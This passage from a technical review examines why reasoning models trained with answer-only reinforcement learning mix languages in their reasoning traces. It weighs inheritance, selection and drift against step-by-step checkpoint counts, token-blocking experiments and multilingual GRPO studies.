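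Researchers could separate the two causes by running the base model and several later checkpoints on the same questions, both greedily and at the training temperature. Loops that appear only under greedy decoding would point to the decoding method, while loops that become more common at the training temperature as training continues would point to reinforcement learning. No published test of this kind seems to exist for R1-Zero.

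### Length limits and later recipes

The ByteDance team also changed how training treats responses cut off at the length limit. By default, training penalized them, even when the reasoning was sound and only needed more space. When the team ignored these responses during training, the AIME score rose from 30% to 36%. Used alone, this change also removes the penalty for endless loops.

*DAPO* later adds a penalty for length. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing, and the deduction then grows steadily to a full point at 20,480 tokens. This discourages loops without having to detect them, though it also penalizes long but useful reasoning. With the penalty in place, the score rose from 38% to 41%. The complete method reached 50%, but the largest gain, 8 percentage points, came from replacing questions on which the model's responses were all right or all wrong.

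Wang, Zhou and colleagues raised the response length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps to 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400. Accuracy improved throughout, and responses grew steadily instead of jumping to the limit. A longer prompt that described a conversation between a user and an assistant also made length grow more smoothly, but accuracy still declined late in training.

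The effect of a prompt seems to depend on the model. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, more elaborate prompts caused weak base models to write irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested their longer prompt on a Llama model already trained on instructions and worked solutions, which may have made the prompt easier to follow.

Llama eventually received 220 billion tokens of further pretraining before reinforcement learning. One 3-billion-parameter version then performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. However, its pretraining data included many examples of long reasoning distilled from DeepSeek's models, so it is weaker evidence about what answer-only training produces from an ordinary base model.

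By 2026, practical advice commonly covered the length bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses grow longer but accuracy doesn't improve. Other researchers deliberately encouraged length, as in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), which describes a reward for longer thinking, tested on the repaired 3-billion-parameter Llama and three Qwen3 base models. For the Qwen3 models, it reports gains of 2.5% to 7.6% in average performance on mathematical and other reasoning tests similar to the training tasks. Those gains suggest that useless repetition did not dominate the responses, but accuracy scores don't measure how readable the additional reasoning was.

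## Training runs in which language was tracked step by step

To learn whether language mixing grew during reinforcement learning or was there from the start, researchers have to count languages at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They cannot tell this from counts on a finished model, such as Li and colleagues' figures for R1-Zero. DeepSeek, Li and colleagues, and a team that used translated mathematics problems have each counted languages across checkpoints, and Xie and colleagues plotted Chinese words over their logic-puzzle run. All four started from models that had already had some fine-tuning, so none is an RL-Zero run.

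### DeepSeek's runs with and without a language reward

In an experiment lasting about 5,000 steps, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, once with the language-consistency reward and once without it. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, language consistency gradually declined without the reward and remained stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, but programming scores were slightly lower with the reward.

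DeepSeek published these results as curves, without a table of values. The language consistency axis runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so the average probably never fell far below 86%. An average of 86% could mean that about one word in seven was in the wrong language in every trace, or that one trace in seven was entirely in another language. DeepSeek does not say which, or name the languages involved.

DeepSeek wrote that this model was trained on the same cold-start data as R1, and that data had been filtered to remove mixed languages. Some mixed examples may have got through the filter, but imitating them would explain a constant level of mixing better than a gradual decline in consistency. The comparison is good evidence that consistency can decline because the reward ignores language. It does not show how much R1-Zero's consistency declined, because R1-Zero started from a different model, had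 no cold-start data and trained for about twice as many steps.

GRPO's formula helps explain how a language reward can keep consistency stable even if it changes the score only slightly. Suppose each response gets 1 point for a right answer plus its consistency score, and that four of eight responses score 1 for consistency while the other four score 0.9. If two answers in each set of four are right, a consistent response has an advantage only 0.2 higher than an equally accurate inconsistent one. If all eight answers are right, only the consistency scores differ, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The language reward therefore has the most influence on questions the model always gets right, which would otherwise provide no training signal.

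### The Tina checkpoints

Li and colleagues measured language mixing at seven checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Wang, Asilis and colleagues trained the model for *Tina* (2025), in which they looked for a cheap way to train small reasoning models. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned to reason from R1's outputs, and used a GRPO-style algorithm with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

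Li and colleagues gave each checkpoint English problems from MATH500 and compared the responses that mixed languages with those that did not. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

| Step | Mixed responses | Average score, mixed | Average score, monolingual | Average score, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.320 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 | 0.477 |
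| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 | 0.555 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 | 0.617 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 | 0.562 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | None left | 0.688 |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | None left | 0.688 |

Li and colleagues concluded that mixing increases progressively with training, and that GRPO reinforces mixed responses because they consistently score higher. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second.

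The sample was probably small, because all the percentages are multiples of 1/64 (16, 42, 37, 47, 55 and 64 responses out of 64). A sample of 128 would also fit, but one response to each of the 500 problems would not. With 64 independent responses, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points at step 0 and 12 at step 600. The dip at step 600 could be chance, but the rise from 25% to 100% is far too large for that. If the sample included several responses to each problem, the true margins would be wider.

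Mixed responses had higher average scores than monolingual ones up to step 800. At step 1,200 they averaged 0.555, compared with 0.611 for monolingual responses. If there were 64 responses, only nine were monolingual, so this reversal is weak evidence that mixed responses no longer tended to score higher. By step 1,800 all the sampled responses were mixed, an increase that the scores at step 1,200 do not explain. Once a model almost never produces monolingual responses, GRPO has almost none to reinforce, so training on final answers alone is unlikely to restore them.

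Li and colleagues' comparison of scores also has a problem. They describe the scores as relative to the group average, which in GRPO covers only one question, but their figures match the difference from the average of all responses at the same checkpoint. At step 0, for example, they give mixed responses a lead of 0.118, which is 0.438 minus 0.320. Because that average covers different problems, mixed responses may have scored higher because they were more common on the easier ones. A comparison within each problem would show whether GRPO favoured mixing.

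The scores are hard to interpret. Wang, Asilis and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy on MATH500 at 82.6%, but its average score in Li and colleagues' sample was 0.320. The sample may have contained unusually hard problems, or a short length limit may have cut off many responses. Li and colleagues do not define the score, and it may measure more than accuracy. If there were 64 responses, some must have earned half a point, which could be partial credit for format.

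The model's mathematical ability probably did not double during training. Tina-Open-RS1 was trained with the same data and rewards as Open-RS1, which Dang and Ngo trained from the same starting model in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025). Wang, Asilis and colleagues measured Open-RS1 at 83.6% on MATH500, only one percentage point above the starting model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also reports that an attempt to replicate the Open-RS results found no statistically significant improvement. The model may therefore have scored higher in Li and colleagues' sample because it adapted to the test conditions, for instance by finishing within a length limit.

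The 25% at step 0 is also surprising, because Li and colleagues found no mixing on English problems in two larger models distilled from R1, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. They tested those models with greedy decoding but may have sampled the Tina responses, which could have produced extra switches. The smaller model may also be more prone to mixing. Either way, it mixed languages before its reinforcement learning began, so the training made existing mixing more frequent.

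### Mixing in the original Open-RS runs

Dang and Ngo saw a similar change in their own three runs, though they did not measure it. In the first, unreadable text and languages other than English appeared after about 200 steps. In the second, which added easier problems, mixed-language responses appeared after 150 to 200 steps. In the third, they changed the reward to control length and told the model to "Reply in English only", but mixed-language text still appeared after 200 steps. The checkpoints they released come from step 100 of the first run and step 50 of the other two, before these problems appeared.

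Dang and Ngo's results make it more likely that the rise in the Tina series is real. But accuracy fell in their first two runs when the language problems appeared, whereas scores in Li and colleagues' sample generally rose along with mixing. In the first run, accuracy on 40 contest problems rose from 63% to 70%, then dropped below 60% after 200 steps. Dang and Ngo blame this decline partly on the limit of 4,096 tokens per response, which the model often reached before giving an answer. Mixing and lower accuracy could therefore both be signs of unstable training, without one causing the other.

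### Abandoning the language of the question

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) studies "cross-lingual collapse", its term for reasoning that moves entirely into English. The study translated GSM8K's grade-school problems into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, trained three small instruction-tuned models with GRPO and an answer-only reward, and tracked the share of words in the language of the question.

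The change was most abrupt when the team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Ukrainian problems. Between about steps 100 and 250, the model went from reasoning mostly in Ukrainian to reasoning almost entirely in English, and its accuracy rose sharply. After training, its responses to the test questions were 0.3% Ukrainian and 96.8% English. (The share before training is uncertain, because one table in the paper implies 83% and another implies 98%.)

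Collapse is different from mixing languages within a trace. In one example, a model is asked in Japanese about roses and dahlias in a vase, and it reasons and answers entirely in English without switching languages. It mistranslates the dahlias as daisies but still answers correctly. In another example, a model answers a Korean question in Korean but uses English headings such as "Initial Investment". That trace switches languages repeatedly, but a Korean reader would still understand nearly all of it.

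Measures of consistency treat these cases differently, as three invented examples show. In each, the model has received questions in Korean.

| What the model writes | Responses with a switch | Words in the language of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Half its traces entirely in English, half entirely in Korean | 0% | 50% |
| Every trace half in English, half in Korean | 100% | 50% |
| Two English words in every 200-word Korean trace | 100% | 99% |

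Li and colleagues tracked the share of responses that contained a language switch, while the other two teams tracked the share of words in a given language. The Tina model's 100% doesn't mean that it was less consistent than DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, because its responses could still have been 99% consistent by DeepSeek's measure. Similarly, we can't tell from the average share of words whether the Llama model, halfway through its move to English, mixed the two languages within traces or wrote some traces in English and others in Ukrainian.

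### Why the number of steps is a poor guide

Whether a model stopped using the question's language depended on both the model and the language. The table shows the share of words in the question's language on the GSM8K test, before and after training. The starting values are calculated from the changes given in the paper.

| Language of question | OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) |
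|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8% → 0.3% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Japanese | 86.2% → 2.3% | 97.0% → 96.4% | 96.5% → 95.8% |
| Korean | 93.7% → 14.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
| Thai | 81.7% → 1.4% | 94.2% → 84.1% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 75.8% → 0.3% | 82.9% → 0.3% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

OLMo 2, whose pretraining was mostly in English, switched to English in all five languages. A larger version with 7 billion parameters did the same in Chinese and Korean, the only two languages the team tested it in. This is fairly strong evidence that pretraining matters. The team also argues that models keep languages that are common in pretraining data and lose rarer ones. That fits Chinese and Japanese but doesn't explain why Llama kept Thai and lost Ukrainian, while Qwen did the opposite. The team seems to have trained each combination only once, so some of these results may be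 due to chance.

Chance could easily matter because the process reinforces itself. If English responses to a question are right more often than Korean ones, GRPO makes English more likely. The next batch contains more English responses, and each correct one makes English more likely still. A model that rarely responds in English early in training may never start this process.

The team also tested longer training and found that it did not cause a collapse in Qwen2.5's use of Korean unless harder problems were added. With Korean GSM8K problems alone, the share of Korean words was 94.3% after 1,000 steps and 94.0% after 2,000. When the team added about 7,000 harder problems, the share after 2,000 steps was only 14.5%, but accuracy on MATH500 in Korean was 46.7%, compared with 27.1% without them.

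A comparison with supervised fine-tuning supports this interpretation. After the same model learned from worked Korean solutions to both the easy and hard problems, 96.8% of its words were still Korean. This is expected, since the solutions taught it to write in Korean, but it shows that exposure to hard problems does not by itself make a model stop writing in Korean.

Sampling temperature also made a large difference. When the team lowered it from 1.0 to 0.8 in the Ukrainian run, the model's responses stayed 81.2% Ukrainian. The lower temperature probably gave training fewer chances to reinforce English, which earned more reward. But a low temperature does not reliably prevent language mixing. Xie and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and still saw Chinese words become more common in their English puzzle run.

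Including more languages in the training questions also helped keep responses in the language of the question. Responses to Ukrainian questions were 79.6% Ukrainian when training used Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English questions, but 0.0% when it used only Ukrainian and Korean ones. R1-Zero's training included both Chinese and English questions, which may have had the same effect, but DeepSeek did not test this.

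These differences make it hard to predict mixing from the number of training steps. DeepSeek saw a gradual decline over thousands of steps, the Llama model stopped using Ukrainian in about 150, and the Qwen model kept using Korean for 2,000.

### Gaps in the evidence on RL-Zero models

Nobody appears to have published a count of the languages used at each training step for R1-Zero or any other RL-Zero model. DeepSeek released the final R1-Zero model but not its intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers cannot make this count for R1-Zero.

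The closest recent work on base models, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), measures readability rather than which language a model uses. Sullivan and Koller trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, training each model separately with an answer-only reward and with supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds for each method. They compared selected checkpoints from the two methods but did not track readability throughout training.

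To estimate readability, Sullivan and Koller gave three small instruction-tuned models part of each trace, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it would reach. For traces written by Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, the guesses were less accurate after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even when the trained models had similar accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, there was almost no difference. In one Llama trace, the model confuses the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog itself.

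Sullivan and Koller suggest that traces become harder to read when a model has to learn new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. The other two models had much more to learn. This explanation is plausible, but with only three models and one set of problems, other differences between the models could also explain the result. A clear trace may also score poorly on the test if it states its result only at the end, since the readers saw at most the first 90% of it.

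They also prove that answer-only training sets no upper limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. The proof does not show how much drift to expect after a given number of steps. In a footnote, they question whether language mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people also mix languages.

The Allen Institute's RL-Zero models would be good candidates for a direct count of the languages used during training. In *Olmo 3*, the institute reports that rewards rose quickly in the first couple of hundred steps and more slowly afterwards. It later trained the mathematics and coding versions for more steps, so researchers could compare the shorter and longer runs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tests six of these models, including the longer-trained versions, but it measures how varied their outputs are,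 not which languages they use.

The institute also trained the Olmo 3 base model with random rewards to check whether its test questions had leaked into earlier training. Scores did not improve, which suggested that the questions had not leaked. Counting languages in those responses as well would help show whether wording drifts even when the reward is unrelated to the answer. If mixing increased only when the model was rewarded for correct answers, that would be much stronger evidence that the reward caused it.

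## Why language mixing appears and whether it helps the answer

Language mixing in models trained on final answers has three main explanations. A model may learn to mix languages in pretraining and keep doing so because the reward does not correct it. Training may favor mixing because mixed-language traces reach the right answer more often. Or the wording may drift because the reward does not constrain it. More than one of these could be true of the same model, but the explanations lead to different predictions.

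| Prediction | Inheritance | Selection | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing during training | Stays near the base model's level | Rises if mixed traces do better on the same question | Changes by chance |
| Repeated runs from one starting model | Similar | Similar | Different |
| Accuracy when mixing is prevented | Little change | Falls, if mixing itself helps | Little change |

### What GRPO does with a useful habit and a useless one

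Suppose that a fraction m of a model's responses to a question mix languages. Mixed responses are right with probability p_mix, and monolingual ones with probability p_mono. In a large group, GRPO's formula gives these average advantages, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards:

Mixed: (1 − m)(p_mix − p_mono) / s

Monolingual: −m(p_mix − p_mono) / s

If a quarter of the responses mix languages, and 60% of those are correct compared with 50% of the rest, the mixed responses have an average advantage of +0.15 and the monolingual ones −0.05, so training makes mixing more common.

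GRPO reinforces features that are more common in successful traces, whether or not they caused the success. If the model happened to check its work more carefully in mixed traces, mixing would spread along with the checking even if it contributed nothing. A rise in mixing during training therefore isn't enough to show that mixing helps, and researchers have to test that by preventing it.

When mixed and single-language responses are equally accurate, the average advantage of each is zero, but individual groups still push the model toward or away from mixing. In a group of eight with four right answers and one mixed response, every token of the mixed response gets an advantage of +1 or −1, with equal probability. These pushes cancel out over many runs but not within a single run, because each update changes the model that generates the next batch. The resulting drift can look like a trend,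 because if a model starts out writing only English, any change in how much it mixes languages is an increase.

How strongly training selects for language mixing also depends on how common mixing already is. In a simplified model where training adjusts only the probability of mixing, m, the push towards mixing is proportional to m(1 − m), so it is about 25 times weaker when 1% of responses are mixed than when half are. A language model that already mixes languages fairly often after pretraining is therefore much easier to push towards more mixing.

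### Habits from pretraining and from worked examples

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero's mixing may come from its Chinese and English pretraining data, but does not test this. It would explain which languages appear, but it explains less well why both appear in one trace, since a model can learn two languages from documents that each use only one. Li and colleagues note that natural mixing is far more common in speech than in the text used for pretraining, though that text contains some.

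If R1-Zero inherited language mixing from its base model, the two should mix languages at similar rates, but R1-Zero did so less often in the counts. This could be because R1-Zero learned to stop after the answer, which would have removed any switches in the base model's irrelevant text. The counts are therefore compatible with inheritance and give no sign that training added mixing.

Inheritance from an earlier model poorly explains the language mixing in QwQ-32B-Preview. Li and colleagues found that it switched languages on 77.4% of Chinese problems, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model Qwen lists as its starting point. Something in the reasoning training raised the rate almost ninefold, possibly reinforcement learning or worked examples that mixed languages.

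Training on worked examples can increase language mixing. Wang and colleagues compared three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs with the models they came from. Average language entropy on logic puzzles in six languages rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for the 14-billion-parameter model, from 0.17 to 0.26 for the 32-billion and from 0.07 to 0.23 for the 70-billion. On Chinese puzzles, however, the 32-billion-parameter model's entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

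Across the fifteen languages Wang and colleagues studied, mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and the models usually returned to the question's language for the final answer. To find out why, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. A language model computes each token through a stack of layers, and the logit lens shows which token an intermediate layer would produce if the computation stopped there. For Hindi puzzles, the 70-billion-parameter model's intermediate layers mostly produced tokens in Latin script. Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, appeared only in the last layers.

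As the puzzles became harder, Latin script became more common both in these layers and in the written traces. For Arabic and Hindi puzzles, the two had correlations of 0.72 to nearly 1.00. However, each correlation covers only seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that rise with difficulty will be correlated. Some of the correlation may also be automatic, because a layer that is about to produce an English word is likely to show Latin script.

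The model's preference for Latin script when reasoning about Hindi questions suggests that English is the easier language for it to work in, probably because of its pretraining. But Wang and colleagues did not trace the preference to any stage of training.

### When English earns more reward

The best evidence for selection comes from models that stopped using the question's language altogether. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct switched to English while training on Ukrainian problems, and its accuracy on the Ukrainian version of GSM8K rose by 17.1 percentage points, to 70.9%. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* attributes the switch to selection, because English responses earned more reward.

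In three runs with narrower sampling (a lower temperature or top-p setting), the model kept mostly to Ukrainian and reached between 63.5% and 65.6%. By this comparison, English accounts for about 5 to 7 points of the 17-point gain. Narrower sampling may also have kept the model from finding better ways to reason, so language may not explain the whole difference. But a language-consistency reward, which does not narrow sampling, also kept the reasoning in Ukrainian and reduced the gain.

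A rise in accuracy alone is weaker evidence that switching to English helps. The same Llama model gained 16.3 points on Thai problems while still writing mostly in Thai, so it could improve almost as much without switching. Outside mathematics, the benefit of English was small at best. On general-knowledge questions in Korean, a Qwen model that had mostly switched to English scored 33.4%, compared with 31.0% for a version that a language reward had kept closer to Korean. The mostly English version had also trained on harder problems, which may explain the difference.

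In these runs, training mostly favored the language the model handled better, rather than mixing. A model that is good at both languages should also gain less from switching, which may be why the Llama and Qwen models kept to Chinese when trained on Chinese problems. R1-Zero's base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English, so it probably gained less from switching than a small model working in Ukrainian would.

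### Barring English from Chinese reasoning

To test whether language mixing helps QwQ-32B-Preview, Li and colleagues prevented it. When the model responded to a Chinese question, they blocked every English token outside mathematical expressions, so the model had to continue in Chinese. On MATH500, the model scored 90.6% without this restriction and 5.6 percentage points lower with it (p = 0.0017).

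A loss of 5.6 points is 28 problems out of 500. If each problem was scored as right or wrong, that p-value implies that about 54 answers went from right to wrong and about 26 from wrong to right. Any disturbance to the text could cause some of these changes, since one different word early in a long trace can lead to a different solution. But such random changes are unlikely to produce a net loss this large.

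On Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the restricted model did better. Li and colleagues think that QwQ-32B-Preview is stronger in Chinese on these problems, because most similar problems in its pretraining data were probably in Chinese, but that it switches to English anyway. Its unrestricted scores are consistent with this: 87.7% on the Chinese versions and 84.3% on the English ones, whereas on MATH500 it did slightly better in English. Chance may have contributed to the reversal, since each Gaokao Cloze problem changes the score by about 0.85 percentage points and the researchers gave no p-value for it.

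Blocking tokens could reduce accuracy even if mixing had no benefit. Suppose the model assigns a 95% probability to "undefined", and its next most likely tokens are a Chinese comma at 2% and a suitable Chinese word at 1%. If English is blocked, greedy decoding selects the comma, and the model must continue from a sentence it would almost never have written.

The restriction could also remove useful steps. QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes used English for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" before it rechecked a result. If it had learned to recheck mainly after such phrases, blocking them might prevent the check.

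Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself may reduce performance. A useful control would be to block equally probable Chinese words and measure how much performance drops. DeepSeek's comparison of training with and without a language reward avoids this problem, because the rewarded model learns to write in one language. Li and colleagues cite that comparison as support for mixing, but the reward made little difference in mathematics, the subject they tested.

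They also acknowledge that their experiments cover only mathematics and only two languages, English and Chinese, and that they mainly used QwQ-32B-Preview to test whether mixing helps. They say their claim that RLVR promotes mixing is preliminary.

### Choosing which switches to allow

Li and colleagues then tried to separate helpful switches from harmful ones. They looked at places where QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages, and at others where it could plausibly have continued in either language and they could force a switch. At each place, they compared the full response with and without the switch. Across 2,670 cases from Gaokao Cloze, switching made no difference to whether the answer was right 76% of the time, helped 14% of the time and did harm 10% of the time. They did not compare these results with the effect of changing a word within one language, so some switches may have changed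 the answer only because any change to the text could have done so.

The researchers used these cases to train a probe, a small neural network that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a switch will help. While the model wrote new responses, the probe blocked switches it predicted would be harmful and forced ones it predicted would be helpful. They tested it on five random splits of the problems, holding out a fifth each time. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12.

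A fifth of Gaokao Cloze is about 24 problems, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per test. The researchers' measure of the probe's decisions was also close to zero on that set. The MATH500 result is somewhat stronger, with about one and a half extra correct answers out of 100. To show that the probe's choices matter, the researchers would need to compare the probe with a version that blocks and forces the same number of switches at random.

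### A stronger language or a mixture of languages

Wang and colleagues also blocked tokens, but they chose the tokens by writing system and blocked them only in the reasoning trace. They gave knights-and-knaves puzzles to the three models fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The table shows the average share of puzzles solved.

| Language of question | No restriction | Question's script only | Latin only | Chinese characters only | Latin and Chinese |
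|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |

Blocking Latin-script tokens on Chinese questions lowered the score by only one point, far less than on MATH500 with QwQ-32B-Preview. The models were different, and logic puzzles need fewer technical terms than mathematics. The result also shows that blocking tokens doesn't always lower scores much.

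For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the models did best on average under a restriction that prevented their usual language mixture. Restricting reasoning to Latin script raised accuracy by 14 to 24 points over unrestricted reasoning, and also allowing Chinese characters did not raise it further. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from reasoning in a language the models handle better, presumably English in the Latin-script case, rather than from switching between languages.

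The one exception is the 32-billion-parameter model's result on Arabic puzzles. It solved 81% when it could use both Arabic and Chinese script, compared with 49% in Latin script alone and 45% in Chinese alone. The other two models showed no such jump, so the effect may be specific to that model.

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026), the largest recent analysis, also separates the choice of language from the amount of switching. It covers 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in seven languages including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. Responses written mainly in English had about 54% higher odds of being right than responses written mainly in the question's language. For example, that would mean a 61% chance of being right instead of 50%.

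Among mixed responses, frequent switching was associated with wrong answers, and an even balance of languages with right ones. Both can be true because a trace that switches from Hindi to English halfway through is evenly balanced but switches only once. In a separate set of about 7,000 traces from 15 models, Lin and Jurgens found no significant link between the frequency of switching and accuracy.

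Their statistical model was designed to account for question difficulty, which matters because a language model may switch languages when it is already struggling. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes changed language completely when it was stuck, and often still failed. Such switches would accompany wrong answers without causing them, which may have happened in Xie and colleagues' logic puzzles.

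Another experiment by Lin and Jurgens supports the stronger-language explanation. They fine-tuned the three models to translate ordinary sentences into English, without any examples of reasoning. The models then switched languages less frequently, and their accuracy in four languages with little training data rose by 1.7 points. Better translation may have let them translate a question into English accurately and keep reasoning in English. None of the three is an RL-Zero model, so the experiment does not show which behavior answer-only training would favor.

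### Drift and the search for shorter wording

Nobody appears to have tested drift directly in an open model. A reader commenting on the online post *The unintelligibility is ours* suggests that drift explains why OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The reader argues that repeating a word is inefficient, so o3's wording more likely changed slowly because nothing rewarded keeping it the same. This is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI has not fully described how it trained o3, and the example shows strange vocabulary rather than language mixing.

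The reader was responding to the idea that models develop odd wording because it is shorter, which would be a form of selection. Some English terms do take fewer tokens than their Chinese equivalents, but an answer-only reward doesn't favor brevity unless a response is close to the length limit. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives* describes a small experiment on the question, but its author presents it as quick thoughts, so it should carry little weight.

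Results from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model are better evidence for drift, though still indirect. The model's language consistency fell when the reward did not depend on language, and preventing that fall made little difference to its performance in mathematics. Drift would explain both results, but so would training that selected some other useful habit that happened to accompany mixing.

Chance alone is a less likely explanation for the Tina series. If the share of mixed responses had an equal tendency to rise and fall, it would have at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 100% from its starting value of 25%. Dang and Ngo's related runs moved the same way, so something was probably pushing these models towards mixing, possibly selection or unstable training.

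### Which explanation fits which model

The evidence is strong enough to favour an explanation for only some of the models.

| Model | Best-fitting explanation | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Ukrainian problems | Selection of English | Fairly high | Accuracy rose with the switch, and runs kept in Ukrainian gained less |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Worked examples or selection | Low | Mixing rose far above the starting model's level, but its training is undisclosed |
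| Tina-Open-RS1 | Inherited mixing that training increased, perhaps by selection | Moderate | It mixed languages from the start, and related runs moved the same way |
| DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model | Drift | Moderate | A language reward stopped the decline at little cost in mathematics |
| Xie and colleagues' puzzle model | Drift | Low | Chinese words spread although responses containing them generally scored lower |
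| Mistral's early runs | Drift | Low | Russian words are unlikely to help with English mathematics problems |

Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is the closest match to R1-Zero, but Xiaomi did not report whether language mixing affected the model's accuracy. Any of the three explanations could apply.

Pretraining explains R1-Zero's choice of languages well, and there is no evidence that mixed traces received more reward. Training could still have reinforced mixing on harder problems, where a second language might be more useful. Researchers could take a set of hard Chinese problems, sample many R1-Zero responses to each, and compare the accuracy of mixed and monolingual responses on each problem. The released weights are enough for this test, but it would show only how much mixing could help the finished model, not how much it helped during training.
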